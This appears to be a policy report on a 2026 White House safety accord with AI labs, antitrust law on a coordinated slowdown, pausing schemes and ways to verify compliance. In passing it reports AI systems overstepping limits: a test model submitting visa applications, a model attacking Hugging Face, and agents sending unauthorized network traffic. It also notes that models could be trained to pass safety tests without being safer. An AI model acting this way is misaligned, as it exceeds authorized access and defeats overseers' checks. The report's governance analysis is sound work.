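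Supporters argue that the accord leaves room for innovation. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said this includes innovation in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

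Two of the signatories were more reserved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta each called the accord a start.

Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, and warned that incidents like the recent hacks would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the danger. His point about the race resembles Gan's prediction that audits alone would leave most of the risk in place because companies would still be racing.

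Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. This makes the accord easier to keep, but it also means that full compliance might change little.

### What the companies had done by December

The accord originally had no dates. In October Trump put four officials in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force planned a system for developers to report hacks and other incidents, and Clayton became co-leader of a working group on the accord. Its first case involved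 an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

The companies and the task force agreed on dates on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
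| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. For example, by January 1, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

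However, the deadlines cover only the start of the work. A company can meet the first audit deadline by signing a contract, and it has no deadline for completing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should monitor, and that the White House said the companies "will aim" to take the measures. A company that misses a deadline faces no clear penalty.

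The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of with each one separately. If the forum collected and shared information on their progress, each company could see how far the others had gotten. Like the fixed dates, this would give the companies a little more assurance about each other than the 2023 and 2024 pledges did.

### Did the pledges tip?

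The number of published safety frameworks rose from one in September 2023 to twelve in early 2025. This looks like a tipping process, in which each new framework made the next company more willing to publish, but companies might also have published because frameworks take little effort to produce or because they expected regulation.

Suppose writing a framework costs one of the five equal companies 0.2 in staff time and earns it 1 in goodwill from customers and officials, whatever its rivals do. The table compares the company's gain from writing a framework with its gain from slowing down.

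| Other companies that comply | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from publishing a framework | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gain from slowing down | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

All five companies publish their frameworks without waiting for the others, because each gains from publishing even if it acts alone. Publishing therefore has no critical mass. Each company would still refuse to slow down unless it expected three others to slow down too, so an observer who saw the five frameworks appear one after another might wrongly conclude that the companies had learned to trust each other.

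The record fits this explanation fairly well. The companies wrote the documents but left out the expensive parts, such as a level of capability at which they would stop. Their lowest scores were for securing model weights, which costs money and can slow research, although some companies may have scored zero because they keep their security measures secret.

Expected regulation also explains part of the record. A company might publish a framework to influence a future law or to persuade legislators that no law is needed. In that case, companies should have lost interest when regulation became less likely. Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers at the Paris summit emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks. About seven companies still published frameworks around that time, but the EU's rules were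 only six months away, and most of these companies sold their products in Europe.

Some companies had reasons of their own. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, needed the US government's permission to buy advanced chips, so it had a particular interest in looking careful.

The evidence for mutual assurance is weaker. If companies had published only because their rivals did, the eight signatories that never appeared on METR's list should have discouraged the others. None of the twelve companies on the list withdrew its framework in response, but they may have cared only about their closest rivals, nearly all of which had published. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a better test because Anthropic is one of the leaders. Google DeepMind did not weaken its framework in its next update, two months later. This suggests that its policy did not depend on Anthropic's,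 but it is only one case, and the update may have been nearly finished when Anthropic dropped its promise.

The timing cannot settle the question either. About seven of the twelve frameworks appeared close to the deadline. This would happen if companies were waiting for a common date before committing themselves, but also if they did not care about their rivals and disliked missing a deadline.

### What would tell the explanations apart

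An unexpected change by one company would reveal more than a shared deadline about whether each company's compliance depends on the others', and the accord may soon provide such a change. If one signatory has no auditor on January 1 and the others then let their own January deadlines slip, that would suggest that each complies only as long as the rest do. If the others carry on as planned, they probably have another reason to comply, or the measures are too small a burden for a rival's conduct to matter.

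Researchers could also concentrate on costly steps. The clearest example would be a company that postponed a valuable release because its auditor had found a problem. If rivals then became more willing to postpone their own releases, assurance would be a better explanation than low cost. If rivals instead sped up their releases to win customers, that would be evidence of a prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers could measure the effect of expected regulation by comparing companies that a law covers with similar companies that it does not. A developer with no business in Europe or California gains little from preparing for their rules. If such developers published frameworks as detailed as everyone else's, regulation could not be the main reason. But few frontier developers fit that description, and the Chinese ones face rules at home.

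Internal records would be the most direct evidence, because they might show whether executives asked what their rivals were doing before deciding to comply. Companies rarely publish such records, but a court case can force them to. OpenAI already faces a class action over its model's attack on Hugging Face, according to Duball. The Times based its report about ignored warnings on company emails.

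### Why this record is a weak test of conditional pledges

AI companies might keep a conditional pledge even though their average score on the unconditional ones is only about one half. A company can break an unconditional pledge for a reason that a conditional pledge would have taken into account.

Suppose all five equal companies promise unconditionally to slow down, but Dogwood and Elm never intend to comply. Alder, Birch and Cedar start to slow down, discover that each has only two complying rivals, and give up. An observer counts five broken promises, even though Alder, Birch and Cedar would have kept theirs if either Dogwood or Elm had complied. If each company had instead pledged to slow down only if three others did, and inspectors had checked, those three would not have had to break a promise.

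It is also possible to infer too much from a kept pledge. If all six signatories of the accord hire an auditor by December 31, that would show they can meet a shared deadline for a task that takes little time away from developing models. It would be much weaker evidence that they would give up six months of progress if their rivals agreed to do the same.

At Seoul, companies promised to withhold models that are too risky, which is the pledge most like a slowdown. It has hardly been tested, because few companies specified thresholds at which they would have to stop. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 came closest, but it did not depend on what rivals did.

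None of the three pledges required a company to state how many rivals it needed to take part, or which ones, so the compliance record cannot show where a tipping point might be or whether one exists. The record does show which terms companies can interpret in their own favor. A conditional pledge that depended on words such as "deployed", "frontier" or "as appropriate" would be open to the same disputes, and each company could also use a rival's interpretation as a reason to stop complying.

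## Can rival developers lawfully agree to slow down, and check each other?

A company can rely on a conditional pledge only if its rivals write down exactly what they will do and let somebody check that they do it. In the United States, those written commitments could also be evidence against them, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.

### What American antitrust law forbids

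Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, because these almost always hurt customers. These agreements, which lawyers call illegal per se, include those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output.

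*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) appeared in the legal publication Lawfare in late June, after Anthropic's statement about a conditional pause. Felstead warned that a joint pause could count as a limit on output, because the companies would be promising one another not to develop or release products. If a court found the agreement illegal per se, their reasons for pausing would not matter.

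Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 an engineers' society went before the Supreme Court to defend an ethics code that banned competitive bidding. It argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, and the court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with these companies, but few company lawyers would want to depend on that.

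Section 1 applies only to agreements, so any company may slow down on its own. An if-then commitment is fairly easy to defend because it doesn't depend on what other companies do. A conditional pledge is harder to defend. If Alder announces that it will slow down provided Birch does, and Birch replies that it will too, a plaintiff could describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance.

Four subscribers to AI services made roughly this argument on September 18, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's September essay on slowing down as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they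 do not object to companies deciding independently to slow down. The companies could answer that their executives merely hold similar opinions, since similar conduct does not by itself prove an agreement. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The plaintiffs want triple damages, which the Sherman Act allows. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue too, so a company could face several cases over one agreement. If joining brings each of the five equal companies an expected legal cost of 1.5, a company with three complying rivals loses 0.5 by complying instead of gaining 1, and one with four complying rivals gains 1.5 instead of 3. The agreement could survive one holdout without the legal cost, but with it the agreement needs all five companies. A legal cost above 3 would end the agreement even if all five wanted it.

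### Standards and test results are safer

Companies can cooperate on safety without limiting their speed, and courts would probably treat this more gently.

| What the companies do | Likely legal test | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to pause or slow down | Possibly illegal per se | Any firm limit on training or releases |
| Adopt a common safety standard | Rule of reason | A standard that works as a speed limit or shuts out newcomers |
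| Exchange the results of safety tests | Rule of reason | Results that reveal release plans or other commercial secrets |

A federal law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to organizations that develop standards, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The act also covers many joint research projects, including the exchange of research information, and can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not protect a joint pause.

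In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators. If so, antitrust law discourages the exchange that would be most useful for a conditional pledge, since rivals can already test each other's released models without permission.

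A testing standard may be easier to sustain than a limit on development speed, and the law gives companies a second reason to start with testing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a standard strict enough to delay every new model by six months would have much the same effect as a pause, and a court might recognize this.

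### Ways to make a pause lawful

Felstead's two Lawfare articles propose several remedies, which differ in how much protection they would give against a private lawsuit.

| Remedy | What it would do | Would it stop a private lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Explain how the Justice Department and the FTC would judge safety agreements | No |
| Business review letter | Give the Justice Department's view of one specific proposal | No |
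| Wider research law | Extend the rule of reason to temporary pauses tied to a specific danger | No, but the plaintiffs might win less |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks | Yes, for the sharing it covers |
| Law requiring the pause | Replace the companies' agreement with a legal duty | Largely |

So the quickest remedies give companies the least protection. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not bind the subscribers who sued in September or a state attorney general. It could still help, because a judge might take the department's view seriously.

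Amodei suggested that the government mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions. The government would not have to take part, but would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Informal encouragement would not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not escape the Sherman Act by showing that officials had known about their scheme and tacitly approved of it.

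In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a politically mixed group of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or review letters. One expert pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

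### Should the companies wait for permission?

Sam Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin. Stan reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite both statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

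Altman is right about anything a company can do alone, such as letting in outside evaluators, and probably about most joint testing. His argument is much weaker for a joint limit on speed, the step companies say they cannot take alone.

Critics worry less about the delay than about who would benefit from a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao, who are on the other side of the debate over corporate power, called the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

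The objection has force because the companies that would write the rules have the most to lose from newcomers, but how much force depends on the terms. A limit on training runs so expensive that only the five largest developers can afford them would restrain only those five. A rule that every developer must buy a $50 million audit would barely affect them, but could keep a small company out of the market. A waiver could therefore cover limits on the leaders' own conduct and exclude any rule that applies to smaller companies.

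The government has shown little interest in granting a waiver. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies breaking the rules on collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". No waiver existed when the subscribers sued, and there was no public sign of one by early December.

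New guidance looks more likely. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and this year they opened a joint inquiry into new ones. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, asked the agencies to presume that genuine joint research and testing of AI helps competition. That presumption would make it legally safer to exchange test results but would not legalize a pause.

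### The position in Europe

An American waiver would not protect companies in the European Union, where Article 101 of the EU's founding treaties also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. But European law exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

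Two older cases suggest how this might apply. In 1999 the European Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, and counted the environmental benefits in the agreement's favor. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority objected when power companies jointly planned to close five old coal plants. It expected consumers to lose more from higher electricity prices than they would gain from cleaner air.

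A standard that kept only the least safe AI models off the market would resemble the washing machine agreement. A pause would be closer to the coal plan, because companies would be withholding products that customers want. They would have to show that consumers gained more in safety than they lost by waiting, which would be difficult because experts disagree widely about the danger. There is no European ruling on an AI pause.

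### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed design for a joint pause comes from Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
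3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

This is an if-then commitment that a whole group shares. Alder might have to stop because Birch failed a test. Companies could combine it with a conditional pledge by agreeing that the scheme starts only when, for example, four of the five have signed.

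Sharing the trigger makes pauses more frequent. If each of the five companies has an independent 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, a company that paused only for its own failures would pause about once in ten years. Under the scheme, the chance of at least one pause in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If Alder's models are safer than its rivals', joining adds more pauses for Alder than Alder's membership adds for each rival.

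Because one member's failure pauses everyone, each member also has a reason to help the others pass, perhaps by sharing its safety research. But the arrangement creates bad incentives too. A company could train its models to do well on the tests without making them safer. A leading company might fake a failure to hold back its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might welcome any pause that gave it time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions and protection for whistleblowers, which would make cheating harder but not impossible.

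They describe four versions of the scheme. The legal assessments in the table are Felstead's.

| Version | Who checks compliance? | Risk under US antitrust law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Low, because there is no agreement | Companies cannot rely on one another |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, with penalties in a contract | High, and possibly illegal per se | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
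| Mutual auditor | One auditor, which has a separate contract with each developer | Lower, but still significant | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Required pausing | A regulator | None for obeying the law | Legislation is slow, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

OpenAI's pause in August was close to the voluntary version. Under any of the other three versions, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might also have had to stop work on similar models.

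Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor offers the best balance for now, and that governments should eventually require pausing by law. They expect separate contracts with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem, though they note they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is more doubtful, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. American courts have treated separate contracts with one middleman as a single conspiracy when each party knew its competitors were signing too. Objective tests and an independent auditor would strengthen the argument for applying the rule of reason.

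Notification, inspection and penalties make a pause more reliable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Only a legal requirement gives companies reliable inspection without that risk.

Alaga and Schuett also advise members not to retaliate against developers that stay outside. An agreement in which members refuse to do business with holdouts might therefore add a second antitrust problem. It would be safer for governments to impose such a penalty.

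### What rivals would need to see

Even if the companies found a lawful way to agree, each would still need to know whether the others had slowed down. They could watch four things.

| What to observe | Who could observe it | How a company might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Data center operators, cloud providers or monitoring devices on chips | Split a run between sites or use chips nobody has registered |
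| Unreleased models | Evaluators inside the company | Keep its best model from them |
| Research effort | Evaluators who can see what staff and computers are working on | Describe capability research as safety research |
| Safeguards | Outside testers and auditors | Have them test one version and use another |

Research effort is probably the hardest to judge, even when everyone is honest. Training a model on human feedback can make it both safer and more useful, so an inspector could not simply classify each project as either safety or capabilities research. Members might instead limit the total computing power for research on frontier models, because an inspector could measure it.

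No single measurement would be enough to verify a slowdown. An inspector who counted only large training runs might miss a company that used a pause to improve its methods on small models. Once the pause ended, that company could apply the improvements at full scale and get ahead of its rivals.

### Evaluators with badges

In September Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Huamani and Chan reported that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. By early December there was little public evidence that evaluators were working at either company on these terms. The White House accord also requires auditors, but under a separate arrangement.

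Outside evaluators placed inside a company could shorten the delay in detecting secret racing, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, but they might be as slow as the company's own staff to understand what they see. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic from its AI agents in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

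Rosenbacke and colleagues also object that evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. This limit matters if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from running. For a conditional pledge, evaluators instead need the right to tell the other members when a company stops complying, so that those members can speed up in response. The September promises are therefore incomplete as a way of checking rivals unless evaluators may make such reports.

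The evaluator could report only "complying" or "not complying" to the other members. They would then learn nothing about Alder's methods or release dates, which would protect its secrets and reduce the antitrust risk of sharing commercial information. The other members would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, so Alder should not be able to choose, pay or dismiss the evaluator on its own.

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they agreed, in a 1987 treaty, to inspect each other's missile sites. Each country also stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, where they could check what left the factory without learning how the missiles were built. Missiles are easier to count than improvements to an AI model, but evaluators could similarly monitor a few steps that every large AI project has to go through, such as the approval of a training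 run.

### Checking the chips

Hardware could provide evidence that depends less on a company's cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adding to AI chips a secure processor that could prove to outsiders how a chip had been used. It might show that a data center had not exceeded an agreed amount of training. The processor could also enforce such limits.

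Rivals would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries design it together or each supply part of it, and that inspectors oversee the factories. An international body would keep a register of AI chips and data centers. Inspectors would also take random chips apart to look for tampering. If they examined one chip in every 1,000, their chance of finding at least one bad chip would be about 10% if there were 100 bad chips, 63% if there were 1,000, and 95% if there were 3,000. The method therefore works best against large-scale cheating, the kind that training a frontier model would require.

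The main gap is chips that lack the processor. A company or country could secretly make or stockpile them, and the inspectors' sampling would not find them. Aarne and Petrie would rely on the register and intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centers. They think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but one that states would trust with their security would take longer.

Companies in the same country could start with a simpler check. Their cloud providers already record how much computing power they rent, and an auditor could compare those records with electricity use and chip purchases. This would not show what the computers were doing, so it would work best alongside evaluators inside each company.

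### Why slow detection rewards cheating

Suppose a developer, Alder, joins a two-year agreement to slow down. It earns 10 a month while everyone complies and 14 a month if it secretly races while the others stay slow. Once the others notice, everyone races and Alder earns 6 a month. If everyone complies for the full two years, Alder earns 240.

| Months before rivals notice | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
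|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's total if it cheats from the start | 152 | 168 | 192 | 240 | 288 |

Each month that cheating goes unnoticed adds 8 to its value. Alder does better to comply if rivals notice within a year, and to cheat if they take longer.

The agreement is weaker near its end. If rivals take three months to notice cheating, Alder gains by cheating at any time in the last six months, because too little time remains for them to punish it. Rivals who expect this may cheat earlier. An agreement that members keep renewing, with no fixed end date, gives them less reason to cheat.

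The delay in catching a cheat depends on how good the inspectors are. If they have a 50% chance of catching the cheat each month, they will take two months on average, compared with ten months if the chance is 10%.

Inspectors can also accuse an honest company. Suppose that each month they have a 2% chance of wrongly accusing each of the five companies. The chance of at least one false accusation within a year is then 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, so an agreement that ended at the first accusation would probably not last the year. Members could ask a second inspector to confirm each accusation before anyone speeds up. If that took a month, it would add only 8 to the value of cheating, which Alder and its rivals could tolerate as long as the first inspector was reasonably quick.
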